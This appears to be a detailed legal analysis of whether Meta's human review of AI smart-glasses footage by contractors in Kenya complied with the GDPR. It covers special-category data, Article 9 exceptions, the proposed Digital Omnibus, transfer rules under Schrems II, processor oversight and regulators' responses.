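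Article 10 lets a company use data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where the law authorises it. If a wearer tells the assistant that a named neighbour has been convicted of shoplifting, the recording probably contains such data, and Meta would then need a law that allows it to keep the recording. Asking about the penalty for shoplifting does not reveal an offence.

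### The broad and the narrow reading

The Court of Justice read Article 9 broadly in Case C-184/20 (2022). Lithuania required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. Readers can usually infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that data that reveal a protected matter indirectly, through comparison or deduction, are special-category data.

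A year later, the Court took the same approach in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* to records of people's visits to other websites and apps, such as dating sites. It held that the ban applies whether or not the company wants the sensitive information, and even if the information is wrong. The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

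A single photo can contain mixed data, for example when it shows both a guest and a radio. If what it shows of the guest is sensitive, Meta may not use the part with the radio either, at least until it can separate the two. A batch of a thousand photos is easier to handle, because Meta can remove the sensitive one, provided it knows which one it is.

In 2024 the Court went a little further, holding that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. Data that supports only a probable conclusion about a person's health can therefore count as health data.

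The EDPB had taken a narrower view in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Under these guidelines, footage that shows something about a person's health, such as that they wear glasses or use a wheelchair, is not always special-category data. Article 9 applies when a company processes the footage to deduce protected information, as a hospital does when it monitors a patient's condition by camera.

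The difference matters to a company that receives intimate pictures without seeking them. On the broad reading, Meta breaks the law as soon as it receives a photo that reveals a bystander's health or sex life, even if it only identifies a radio in the photo and then deletes the photo. To comply, Meta would have to block the photo on the glasses or the phone before receiving it. On the narrow reading, Meta may receive the photo and answer the user's question about the radio, and the ban applies only if somebody uses the photo to learn something protected about the bystander.

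Human review can trigger the ban even on the narrow reading. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that the annotators label, describe and categorise objects in pictures and videos. If an annotator labels a clip as showing a couple having sex, the label itself is information about the couple's sex life, as long as someone can still identify them. An annotator who checks whether the assistant recognised a radio deduces nothing about the guest.

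A good argument against taking the broad reading literally is that it would make almost every clear photo of a person special-category data, since skin colour can suggest ethnic origin and thick lenses show poor eyesight. A blind wearer could not lawfully ask the assistant to describe a street with a wheelchair user in it unless the wheelchair user had explicitly consented. A court would probably try to avoid this result.

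However, the Court's judgments are more recent than the EDPB's video guidelines and outrank them, so the guidelines are little help to a company defending itself in court. The EDPB cited the guidelines again in its October 2026 statement on smart glasses, but on the household exemption rather than on sensitive data.

Article 9 covers the sex recordings on both readings, because they directly show people's sex lives. For the guest in Gothenburg, the most defensible answer is probably that undressing alone does not bring the photo under Article 9, but a visible medical device or an intimate scene with another person does.

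### Whether it helps that Meta did not want the material

Former Meta employees told the Swedish newspapers that sensitive data were not meant to be used for training. This is plausible, because a picture of someone on the toilet does little to help an assistant recognise objects such as radios, and it risks the kind of scandal that followed.

Article 9 has no exception for good intentions, and under *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, data can fall under its ban whatever the company intended. Intent can still affect the size of a fine, because authorities consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent. The employees' statement could also hurt Meta, because it suggests that the company had recognised the risk. If annotators kept seeing such clips, Meta would find it harder to call each new clip an accident.

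Meta's best precedent is *GC and Others* (2019), a case about Google's search engine, which inevitably links to some pages with sensitive information about people. The Court held that the ban on processing such information applied to Google, but only within the framework of the company's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to act when a person asked it to remove a link.

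In its draft guidelines on web scraping, published for consultation in July 2026, the EDPB suggests that similar reasoning may help AI developers who collect sensitive data by accident. Law firms have summarised the draft differently. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* emphasises that processing data collected this way is not necessarily unlawful without an Article 9 exception, while Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* warns that Article 9's ban covers even incidental collection. Both readings have a basis in the draft, which starts from the ban and then limits it for developers who meet four conditions.

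The draft concerns data that a company scrapes from outside sources, so Meta could use it for the glasses only by analogy. The analogy is poor:

- **The activity must resemble a search engine's.** Google linked to pages that other people had already published. Meta's software takes a new photo inside a home.
- **The sensitive data must be incidental.** The former employees' statement helps Meta here. But the EDPB means data that get through despite measures to prevent it, so Meta would also have to show that it took such measures.
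- **It must be difficult or impossible to tell whether the data are sensitive.** Meta receives too many photos for people to check each one first. However, it already uses software on people's phones to detect nudity in Instagram messages, so it could hardly argue that looking for naked people is impossible.
- **The company must do what it can to stop the data from spreading.** Among other things, the EDPB expects developers to delete sensitive data as soon as they identify them. If The Next Web is right that annotators had no way to flag footage that seemed to lack consent, Meta would struggle to show that it did this.

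### Explicit consent and data made public

A wearer cannot give either ordinary or explicit consent for someone else, so a clip of a couple having sex needs explicit consent from both people. A wearer who deliberately records sex has agreed at most to the recording, not to a contractor watching it or to its use in training a model.

Even the wearer's consent is doubtful. Explicit consent would require wearers to understand that a person was reviewing the data, and the G7 data protection authorities (2026) said that wearers in the reported scenes of nudity, sex and bathroom visits were probably not explicitly aware of this. The authorities relied on press reports, so their statement is not separate evidence of what happened in Nairobi.

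Meta advises people not to share sensitive information with its AI if they do not want it to use and keep that information. This is sensible advice for someone typing a question about a rash, but it is much less useful when the glasses take a photo to answer a question, because the wearer never sees the photo and a guest who appears in it has never received the advice. Article 9 also has no exception for companies that warned people beforehand, so the advice is at most further evidence that Meta did not want the material.

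The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public also does not cover footage of someone in a bedroom or undressing in a friend's flat. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court required the person to have clearly chosen to make the information accessible to the general public. Even visiting a website or pressing a button on it does not necessarily show such a choice.

The exception might cover some footage from the street. Someone who carries a placard at a march has arguably made a political opinion public, but a passer-by has not, and the assistant could easily mistake one for the other. In its video guidelines, the EDPB rejects the idea that people make their sensitive data public simply by coming within range of a camera.

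Meta therefore has no convincing exception for intimate footage of bystanders. For footage that shows only wearers, it could gain one by asking them for consent in a clear, separate question and accepting a refusal.

### The Digital Omnibus exception for leftover data

The Digital Omnibus would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI systems or their training data despite a company's efforts to keep them out. According to the Council of the EU's summary of the Commission's proposal, the exception would apply only if the company does not aim to process such data, and it would require safeguards.

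The Council then worked on narrowing the exception. Cyprus chaired the negotiations in the first half of 2026, and according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, its revised text excluded data collected through "prompts", the questions and other material that users give an AI system. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (22 June 2026), words the exclusion more broadly. Under recital 33, the exception would not cover sensitive data "directly acquired by or provided to" an AI system during its deployment.

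That wording seems to describe what happens when the assistant uses the camera to answer a question. The wearer asks about the radio, and the assistant, while in use, acquires a photo. Meta could argue that the exclusion covers only answering the question, and that later adding the photo to a training set is part of developing AI, where the exception applies. This argument is possible but strained, because the exclusion depends on how the AI system obtained the data, and copying the photo into a training set doesn't change that.

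KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that under the Council's final position from October, training material may contain sensitive data only as an incidental leftover, not because a company collected them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the AI's outputs and away from third parties. KIberblick does not mention the exclusion for data acquired during deployment. If the exclusion is no longer in the text, Meta has a better chance of using the exception.

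Even then, the exception would not easily cover the glasses. Meta could say with some justification that it does not need the guest to improve how its software recognises radios. But the June draft also requires companies to take effective measures to avoid sensitive data, such as filtering it out at collection, and to record how well those measures work. The workers' accounts would make it hard for Meta to show that its measures were effective. The exception would also not apply if Meta needed the sensitive content itself, for example to train software that recognises nudity.

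Some criticism of the Omnibus goes further than the text on sensitive data supports. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could do "basically anything" with personal data in the context of AI. It is criticising the proposed Article 88bis, which concerns legitimate interests as a legal basis. A legal basis does not lift the ban in Article 9, so the claim is too broad for footage of people having sex. Latvia made a narrower objection in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, a collection of comments on an earlier draft. It argued that an exception for AI alone would undermine the principle that the GDPR treats all technologies alike.

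The text may still change, because Parliament does not expect to adopt its own position until February 2027, according to KIberblick.

If the exception becomes law, it may help Meta more with finished models than with stored photos. Deleting a photo from a training set is easy once someone has found it. Removing what a model has memorised can mean rebuilding the model, which the June draft would not require if the effort were manifestly disproportionate. In that case, Meta would have to delete the guest's photo but could keep a model trained on it, as long as Meta prevented the model from revealing the guest.

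## Whether the footage may be sent to contractors in Kenya

Kenya is a third country under the GDPR, meaning it is outside the European Economic Area. When an annotator in Nairobi opens the Gothenburg photo, the human review must be lawful in itself, and the transfer to Kenya must also satisfy Chapter V of the GDPR. A company can lawfully send personal data to Kenya if it has the right contract and has properly assessed Kenyan law. Meta may have done both, but it has not published the documents that would show this.

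### Two separate tests

Under Article 44, a company that transfers data must comply with Chapter V and with the rest of the GDPR. If Meta has no legal basis for showing the undressed guest to a reviewer, a contract with a company in Kenya can't supply one. Moving the reviewers to Dublin wouldn't help either, because the guest objects to being looked at, wherever the reviewer is.

The transfer rules matter more for ordinary footage. Meta might well be able to justify human review of a photo that shows a radio and the wearer's hand, but it could still break the law by letting someone in Nairobi open that photo without the safeguards Chapter V requires.

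Chapter V of the GDPR exists to stop people losing protection when their data leave Europe. Under the GDPR, the location therefore matters little if the protection is equally good, but the company has to show that it is before sending any data.

### Why viewing from Nairobi counts as a transfer

Showing a photo to an annotator on a screen in Sama's office is a transfer, even if the photo never leaves a server in Luleå. The GDPR doesn't define "transfer", but the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on transfers give three conditions. The exporter must be subject to the GDPR for the processing, it must send the data to another controller or processor "or otherwise make them available", and that recipient must be in a third country. Displaying the photo makes it available to Sama.

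Under the second condition, whether viewing a photo in Kenya counts as a transfer depends on which company the viewer works for. If an employee of Meta's Irish company opened the same photo during a business trip to Nairobi, there would be no transfer under the guidelines, because the employee belongs to the company that already has the data. Sama's annotators work for a different company, so their access is a transfer.

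The Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied the same idea to TikTok in 2025. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, staff of TikTok's parent group, ByteDance, had access from China to data on servers in Singapore and the United States. The DPC treated that access as a transfer to China. So Meta can't resolve questions about Kenya by saying that its data centres are in Sweden and Denmark.

A better argument for Meta would be that blurred pictures are not personal data for the annotators, if the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* applies here. In that judgment, summarised in Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026), the Court of Justice held that data with the names removed may be personal for the company that holds the key to the names but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone.

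Blurring faces might work for a close-up of a radio, but it works badly for a photo of a whole room, where a blurred guest may still be recognisable from a tattoo or from letters on a table. It fails whenever the software misses a face. The pictures would also remain personal data for Meta, which can link them to the wearer's account.

### The routes that Chapter V allows

| Route | What it requires | Could it have covered Sama's work? |
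|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision | The European Commission finds that the country protects data to an essentially equivalent standard | No, Kenya had none |
| Standard contractual clauses | The recipient signs the Commission's model terms, and the exporter assesses the country's law and practice | Yes |
| Binding corporate rules | Regulators approve internal rules for a group of companies | No, Sama was not part of Meta's group |
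| Article 49 exceptions | A specific situation, such as explicit consent or a legal claim | Not for routine labelling |

#### Kenya's adequacy talks

Kenya had no adequacy decision when the Swedish newspapers published their investigation, and it still had none in early December 2026. Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* correctly concluded in March that Meta would need contractual protections.

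The adequacy talks began in May 2024, when Šimek, the EU's deputy ambassador to Kenya, announced them at a conference in Nairobi as the first such dialogue in Africa (*Opening remarks*). Kenya's Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, expected a decision some time in 2025, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*. But in mid-2026 the European Commission's *EU and Kenya strengthen partnership* still described the EU's assessment as positive "so far".

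On 16 November 2026, the EU's justice commissioner and Kenya's Data Commissioner announced that the technical negotiations were over. Their *Joint press statement* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) presented this as a step towards a mutual arrangement, in which Kenya would also recognise the EU's data protection. The European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue* confirmed on 24 November that both sides "will now initiate" the formal procedures.

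On the EU side, the Commission must obtain an opinion from the EDPB and the agreement of a committee of member states, and Parliament can scrutinise the draft decision. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission starts process to maintain free and safe data flows* describes the same procedure for Britain. Brazil's procedure ran only from September 2025 to January 2026, according to *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026). At that pace Kenya could have a decision in spring 2027, although the earlier forecast for Kenya is a reason not to count on it.

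Kenya has a strong economic interest in the outcome. According to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026), the deal should make outsourcing easier, because Kenyan companies could handle European customers' data without additional transfer safeguards. A labelling company that took over Sama's work would benefit directly.

The decision would apply only from its adoption, so it would not help Meta with older footage. Sama's work on the glasses ended in April 2026, and any European picture that annotators in Nairobi opened before then had to be transferred under another legal mechanism.

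#### Standard contractual clauses and the *Schrems II* judgment

The obvious route was standard contractual clauses, contract terms the European Commission has approved for sending data to third countries. The recipient promises to follow the exporter's instructions, keep the data secure, report requests from public authorities and accept the jurisdiction of European regulators. People whose data the company transfers can enforce many of these promises themselves, even though they didn't sign the contract.

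A contract binds Sama but not the Kenyan state. If an intelligence service can lawfully demand the footage, Sama's promise to Meta won't stop it. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Schrems II* (2020), which began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The Court upheld the clauses, but it required the exporter to verify in each case that the destination country's law and practice let the recipient keep its promises. If they don't, the exporter must either add safeguards that make up for the missing protection or stop sending the data.

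This check, called a transfer impact assessment, has to cover the particular transfer, so a general memo on Kenya would not be enough. Meta would have to consider that the data are pictures of people's homes, that a labelling company opens them, and that some show people naked.

Matheson reports that in 2025 Croatia's data protection authority fined a telecommunications company €4.5 million for breaches that included transferring data without valid safeguards or a transfer impact assessment.

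#### Why the Article 49 exceptions do not fit

Article 49 allows some transfers without an adequacy decision or standard clauses. A typical example is a hotel booking, where a travel agent in Stockholm has to send the guest's name to the hotel in Mombasa. These exceptions are for particular situations, and the EDPB interprets them narrowly so that they don't become the normal way of sending data abroad.

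Sending footage continuously to a large workforce for labelling is clearly not an occasional transfer. The contract exception fails because the wearer gets an answer about the radio before anyone reviews the footage, so the review isn't needed to provide the service. Explicit consent would require Meta to explain the risks of sending the data to Kenya and then obtain agreement from everyone in the picture, including the guest. The last-resort exception, for a company's compelling legitimate interests, covers only transfers that are not repetitive and concern a limited number of people, and the company has to notify the regulator.

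### The direct route and the route through the United States

Meta's Irish company could have given Sama access directly under the standard clauses, or it could have sent the pictures to its American parent, which then gave Sama access. The second route is plausible because the parent develops the AI and Sama also had its headquarters in the United States.

If the footage goes through the United States, the first transfer, from the EU to America, is easy to justify. Under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, American companies can certify that they follow a set of privacy principles, and in July 2023 the European Commission found that certified companies protect data adequately. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged that decision. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025, and he appealed. An assessor would still need to check that Meta's certification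 covered data from the glasses.

The framework's rules on onward transfer cover sending the footage from the United States to Kenya. A certified company that passes data to a contractor must limit the contractor's use of it to specified purposes, require the contractor by contract to give the same level of protection as the framework, take reasonable steps to check that it complies, and intervene if it doesn't. The certified company normally remains liable for what the contractor does.

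| | Ireland to Kenya | Ireland to the United States to Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for leaving the EU | Standard contractual clauses with Sama | The Data Privacy Framework, if Meta's certification covers the data |
| Basis for reaching Kenya | The same clauses | A contract that meets the onward-transfer rules |
| Assessment of Kenyan law | The Irish company must make one | The framework does not expressly require one, but the Irish company may still have to verify the protection |
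| Main company to question | The Irish company | The American parent, and the Irish company as controller |

Routing the footage through the United States probably doesn't remove the need to assess Kenyan law, at least if the parent acts as the Irish company's processor. Article 44 of the GDPR expressly covers onward transfers and does not allow them to undermine the regulation's level of protection. In an October 2024 opinion on chains of processors, the EDPB added that the controller must be able to show documents on transfers further down the chain, even when a processor arranges them.

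Meta's position would be better if the American parent were itself a controller of the training data. The parent could then send the data to its own contractor in Kenya under the framework, and the Irish company would have less responsibility for that transfer. But Meta would have to accept that the parent helps decide what happens to Europeans' footage, and the Irish company would need a legal basis for giving the parent that footage for training.

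An assessor has to find out which company gave Sama access and on whose behalf, because the physical path of the data doesn't show which route Meta used. A picture could go straight from a server in Luleå to a screen in Nairobi even if the contract for the work was with the American parent.

### What an assessment of Kenya would examine

#### The Data Protection Act

Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act sets out principles such as purpose limitation and data minimisation, gives people rights over their data, and puts duties on both controllers and processors. Kassait told Privacy Laws & Business that the Act "largely mirrors the GDPR". Kassait was then negotiating for Kenya and had reason to stress the similarities, but the Commission's positive conclusion to the technical talks suggests that the claim is broadly right.

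The Act applies to companies established in Kenya that process data there, whatever the nationality of the people concerned, so it covers a Swedish guest whose picture Sama handles. It also restricts sending the data on to another country. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Kenya Set to Gain Economically from EU Adequacy Decision* (2024) lists the permitted grounds as adequacy, appropriate safeguards, necessity and consent, which closely resemble the European ones.

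The two laws differ most in their fines. The Kenyan Act caps an administrative fine at five million shillings (roughly €35,000) or 1% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. The GDPR caps fines at a fixed sum or up to 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. A fine under the Kenyan Act might worry a small labelling company, but it would hardly affect Meta.

#### The regulator's independence

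An independent regulator is one of the EU's criteria for adequacy, and Kassait stressed its importance. Kenya's President appoints the Data Commissioner, with the National Assembly's approval, for a single six-year term. The single term helps independence because a commissioner who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the government.

allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports an interview from the end of that term, in which Kassait said that the office also scrutinised public bodies and had made recommendations to some. Kassait was less confident about foreign companies and called negotiations with them "lopsided", because Kenya depends on technology from abroad. Reforms that would help the office pursue cross-border cases were still unfinished. The reforms matter for the office's own investigation into the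 glasses because most of the evidence about Meta's decisions is probably in Ireland or the United States.

The Kenyan government also wants outsourcing companies to stay. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports at least 12 publicly documented engagements between Kenya and large technology companies since 2023, and little public information is available about many of the agreements. It also describes how a contractor working for Meta took its problem to the President after a former Facebook moderator sued over working conditions. That was a labour case, and it does not show that anyone interfered with the data protection regulator. A careful assessor would still ask how the regulator would fare in a dispute with a major employer that has access to the President.

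#### State access to the footage

Under *Schrems II*, the most important question is whether Kenyan authorities could obtain the footage, and under what limits. Kenya's constitution protects privacy, and the law on the National Intelligence Service provides for court warrants. But counter-terrorism law allows security agencies to intercept communications, and the Data Protection Act exempts processing necessary for national security. In 2017 the campaign group Privacy International reported that the intelligence service had direct access to Kenyan telecommunications networks.

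Meta could answer that Kenyan intelligence has no obvious interest in a photo of somebody's radio in Gothenburg. The EDPB's recommendations on transfers allow this argument, because they let an exporter consider how authorities apply a law in practice. A troubling statute does not rule out a transfer if the exporter has good grounds to believe that authorities won't use it on this kind of data, but the exporter has to document those grounds.

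If the assessment found that Kenyan law or practice didn't protect the footage well enough, Meta would have few ways to fix the problem. Encryption can protect a file that a foreign company only stores, because the exporter can keep the key in Europe. It can't protect footage from the Kenyan authorities in the same way, because annotators in Kenya have to see it. The EDPB says in the same recommendations that it can't envisage an effective technical measure where the recipient needs readable data and the authorities' powers go too far. The transfer therefore depends on Kenyan law and practice being good enough.

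#### Remedies for people in Europe

Kenya's constitution gives the right to privacy to "every person", not only to citizens. People can complain to the Data Commissioner, and Kenya's Data Protection Act provides for compensation. In principle, a person from Gothenburg who appears in the footage could use these remedies.

In practice, the guest would first have to learn that somebody in Nairobi had seen the picture. The standard clauses offer a more realistic remedy, since the guest could enforce them in a European court and hold the exporter liable for damage the contractor caused. The exporter's liability matters more now that Sama is in liquidation and a claim against it might recover nothing.

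With a well-prepared assessment, Meta could probably have concluded that sending pictures to Kenya was lawful, at least for ordinary scenes. The Commission examined Kenya's legal system for two years and wants to move towards recognising it. But its conclusion in November 2026 can't replace an assessment Meta should have made before the first transfer.

### How Meta had to control the contractor

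Even with a valid transfer route, Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that give sufficient guarantees of protecting the data. The contract must limit the processor to documented instructions, including on transfers, and require confidentiality and appropriate security. It must also set conditions for using subcontractors, allow audits, and require the processor to delete or return the data when the work ends.

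A company must still supervise its contractors after signing a contract with them, as two 2025 fines described by Matheson show. A German authority fined a telecommunications company €45 million for failing to check its contractors properly and for security flaws in its online portal. Poland's authority fined a fast-food company €4 million after a contractor exposed employees' data on a badly configured server. The contractor had made the mistake, but the company was the controller and had not supervised it well enough.

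Meta said it dropped Sama because Sama fell short of Meta's standards, which raises doubts about whether Meta met these duties. If those standards concerned data protection, Meta has to explain when it discovered the problem and why its earlier checks missed it. Sama says nobody told it of any shortfall. If that is true, either Meta's audits found nothing wrong, Meta didn't share the results, or there were no proper audits. If the standards concerned something else, Meta's explanation doesn't show how well Sama protected the footage.

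#### Security in the office

Sama's workers said their office had cameras and banned phones. These are sensible measures to keep annotators from copying clips, and Meta can fairly cite them in its favour.

Security measures protect the footage only from people outside the annotation room. The wife in the bedroom clip would presumably object to the annotator watching her as well as to a leak. To reduce that intrusion, Meta had to limit what annotators received.

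Under the principle of data minimisation in Article 5, a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose. An annotator who checks whether the assistant recognised a radio needs to see the radio, but Meta could crop the picture to show little else. It could also withhold any picture in which software detects a naked person, and give each annotator access only to the current task, for a limited time. Finally, it could provide a button that removes an intimate clip from the queue for everyone. Such a button would cost little to build, and Sama's system lacked one if The Next Web's account is right.

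#### What a small failure rate does to blurring

Meta says it blurs faces, and the workers say the blurring sometimes fails. Both statements can be true. If, for example, Meta's software processed one million faces and missed 1% of them, 10,000 faces would remain visible.

If the software missed 1% of faces at random, an annotator who looked at 100 faces in a shift would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one that it had missed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). After a few days, nearly every annotator would have seen one. Testimony that faces were visible therefore can't show whether the blurring was careless or quite good.

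The 1% is invented, and Meta has not given a real figure. Face-detection software tends to do worse in poor light and with faces that are turned away or partly covered, conditions that are common in bedrooms. A filter that misses 1% of faces overall might therefore miss many more in the scenes where a mistake does the most harm. Meta should test the filter separately on dim indoor pictures and decide beforehand what failure rate it would accept.

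Even perfect blurring of faces would leave naked bodies visible. Blurring is a useful extra protection when annotators have a good reason to see a picture, but it can't justify showing them pictures they don't need.

#### The impact assessment

Meta should have weighed these risks before the work began. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, for example because it involves large-scale processing of special-category data. The assessment must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. It is separate from the transfer impact assessment, which covers the law and practice of the destination country.

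Human review of pictures from the glasses almost certainly meets the threshold for a data protection impact assessment. It involves new technology, many people who don't know about it, and footage from inside homes. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult its regulator before the review starts. An honest assessment would have had to consider what happens when a wearer leaves the camera running in a bedroom, because that accident is easy to predict.

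### What happened to TikTok

The TikTok decision is the closest precedent on remote access. On 30 April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that Europeans' data had protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU when staff in China accessed it remotely. It fined TikTok €530 million and gave it six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

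TikTok appealed, telling the High Court in Dublin that compliance would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the court put the orders on hold until it had heard TikTok's appeal. The DPC then appealed to Ireland's Supreme Court, which dismissed that appeal on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*.

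High Court judge Mulcahy gave the main judgment in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (2026) on 3 June 2026. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the court upheld the DPC's findings that TikTok had broken the law, but set aside the corrective orders. The DPC had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law, and had not explained why TikTok's newer security measures made no difference. It now has to reconsider what to order.

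Reports differ on TikTok's fine. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court left the €530 million fine standing. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* states more precisely that the court upheld the DPC's power to fine TikTok but left the amount for a further judgment. TikTok can continue its data transfers to China in the meantime. *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (The News International, 2026) reported that, as of the end of June, the DPC planned to decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue fresh sanctions.

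The court held that a company must carry out an adequate assessment, which the regulator may examine, and rejected TikTok's argument that a company need only satisfy itself that the data were safe. It also held that the DPC did not have to investigate Chinese law independently, because finding a gap in TikTok's own assessment was enough. By the same reasoning, in a case against Meta the DPC wouldn't have to prove that Kenyan law is inadequate. It could ask Meta for its assessment and look for gaps.

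The court also confirmed that a company must name the countries to which it transfers data. TikTok's privacy policy of October 2021 had not mentioned China. Meta may describe its contractors by category, but on this reading of Article 13 a general reference to vendors around the world would not be enough if one of them is in Kenya. An assessor should check whether Meta's privacy policy named Kenya when a wearer used the glasses.

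The comparison is limited because Chinese law gives the state unusually broad powers over companies, and the Commission has not been negotiating an adequacy decision with China, as it has with Kenya. Meta would probably find a transfer to Kenya easier to defend, provided it had made the required assessment. But it has already lost one case over data transfers. In 2023 the DPC fined it €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under standard clauses that did not make up for the risk of American surveillance. Meta challenged the decision in court.

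TikTok's case also shows that a company's account of its own data can be wrong. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the DPC that it did not store Europeans' data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there two months earlier. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November. A regulator tracing the glasses' footage should therefore inspect access logs as well as ask Meta.

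### What happened to Google Assistant

The facts of the Hamburg authority's 2019 action against Google are closer to those of the glasses case. That July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that contractors were listening to recordings from Google's voice assistant. A contractor had shared more than 1,000 of them. In about 150, the assistant seemed to have started recording without a proper command, and some included bedroom conversations.

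On 1 August the Hamburg authority announced that it had opened proceedings to stop Google's human review for three months. The DPC was already the lead authority for Google, but Article 66 of the GDPR lets another authority take urgent temporary measures in its own territory. Google had already paused the reviews after the leak and promised not to resume them anywhere in the EU for at least three months. Google later said it would ask users to confirm their choice before including their recordings in human review.

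The Google case was about the review of recordings, so it doesn't help decide whether Meta could send footage to Kenya. It does show that a regulator can act much faster on the first of the two tests. Google's reviews stopped within weeks, whereas the DPC opened its TikTok inquiry in September 2021 and was still reconsidering its orders in the summer of 2026. The case also suggests that Google could manage without the recordings for a while, which makes it harder for Meta to argue that a pause would be impossible.

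### The documents that would settle the question

Several documents should exist if Meta followed the rules, and neither Meta nor Sama has published any of them:

- **The contract for Sama's work**, including any standard contractual clauses. It would show which Meta company hired Sama. The annexes to the clauses must also describe the people concerned, the kinds of data and the security measures.
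- **The transfer impact assessment for Kenya.** Its date matters almost as much as its content, because an assessment from March 2026 could not justify transfers in 2025.
- **Meta's records of processing.** Article 30 requires controllers to record transfers to third countries and to name the countries.
- **The data protection impact assessment**, with test results for the face-blurring software.
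- **Audit reports and access logs**, which would show whether Meta checked Sama's work and which pictures annotators opened.
- **Proof of deletion or return.** Sama's work for Meta ended months before its liquidation, so Meta should be able to show what happened to any copies Sama held.

The GDPR doesn't require Meta to publish most of these documents, so they may exist even though Meta hasn't published them. Meta must produce them if the DPC asks. The access logs are the best place to start, because they could show whose footage Sama's annotators opened. If it all came from American and Canadian users, Meta would not have needed a European transfer route for it.

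## How data protection authorities responded

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has the power to demand Meta's access logs for the Nairobi work. It wrote to Meta within a week of the Swedish report, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened a formal inquiry. Kenya's regulator confirmed an investigation in March. No authority is known to have made a decision about the footage. Much of the guidance European authorities have issued since then concerns wearers who secretly film strangers, not contractors who watch what the glasses send to Meta.

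### Why Ireland leads

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" system, a company that operates across the EU has one main regulator. Meta's main European establishment is in Ireland, so under Article 56 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is its only point of contact for cross-border processing. This spares companies from dealing with dozens of regulators that might reach contradictory conclusions about the same photo, but a delay by the main regulator holds up the case for every country involved.

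Companies without an EU establishment do not get this benefit. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data in ChatGPT. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. It could not ordinarily give such an order to Meta, which has one.

Other authorities can still influence the outcome if people in their country are likely to be substantially affected, or if someone has complained to them. When the DPC finishes an inquiry, it must send them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a decision that binds the DPC. In an earlier case about Facebook's data transfers to the United States, the DPC had not proposed a fine, but the EDPB told it to impose one, and it fined Meta €1.2 billion.

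The EDPB can also make the DPC investigate further, a power the EU's General Court upheld in January 2025 in cases about Meta's use of special-category data. But the other authorities can only use these powers once the DPC has produced a draft decision, so they have nothing to object to if it never opens an inquiry into the glasses.

They can ask the DPC for help before that stage. Sweden's authority, IMY, could use Article 61 on mutual assistance to ask the DPC to find out from Meta where contractors view photos from Swedish wearers. The DPC would have to respond within a month and could refuse only on narrow grounds. If it did not respond, IMY could take a provisional measure in Sweden, and the matter would be presumed urgent under the GDPR. Authorities don't normally publish such requests, so IMY may already have made one.

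#### The urgency procedure

Article 66 lets any authority concerned act without waiting for the lead authority if people's rights need urgent protection. Its measures can last up to three months and apply only in its own country. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision on final measures. The Hamburg authority began this procedure against Google's voice assistant in 2019. Two later cases involving Meta's services had very different outcomes.

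In July 2023 Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from relying on contracts or legitimate interests to target advertising at people in Norway based on their behaviour. It then went to the EDPB, which in October told the DPC to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Norway had a strong case because the DPC had already rejected Meta's reliance on contracts, and the Court of Justice had just decided *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*.

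Two years earlier, the Hamburg authority had temporarily banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The EDPB declined to order final measures, largely because it lacked the evidence to establish what Facebook was doing with the data. It asked the DPC to investigate.

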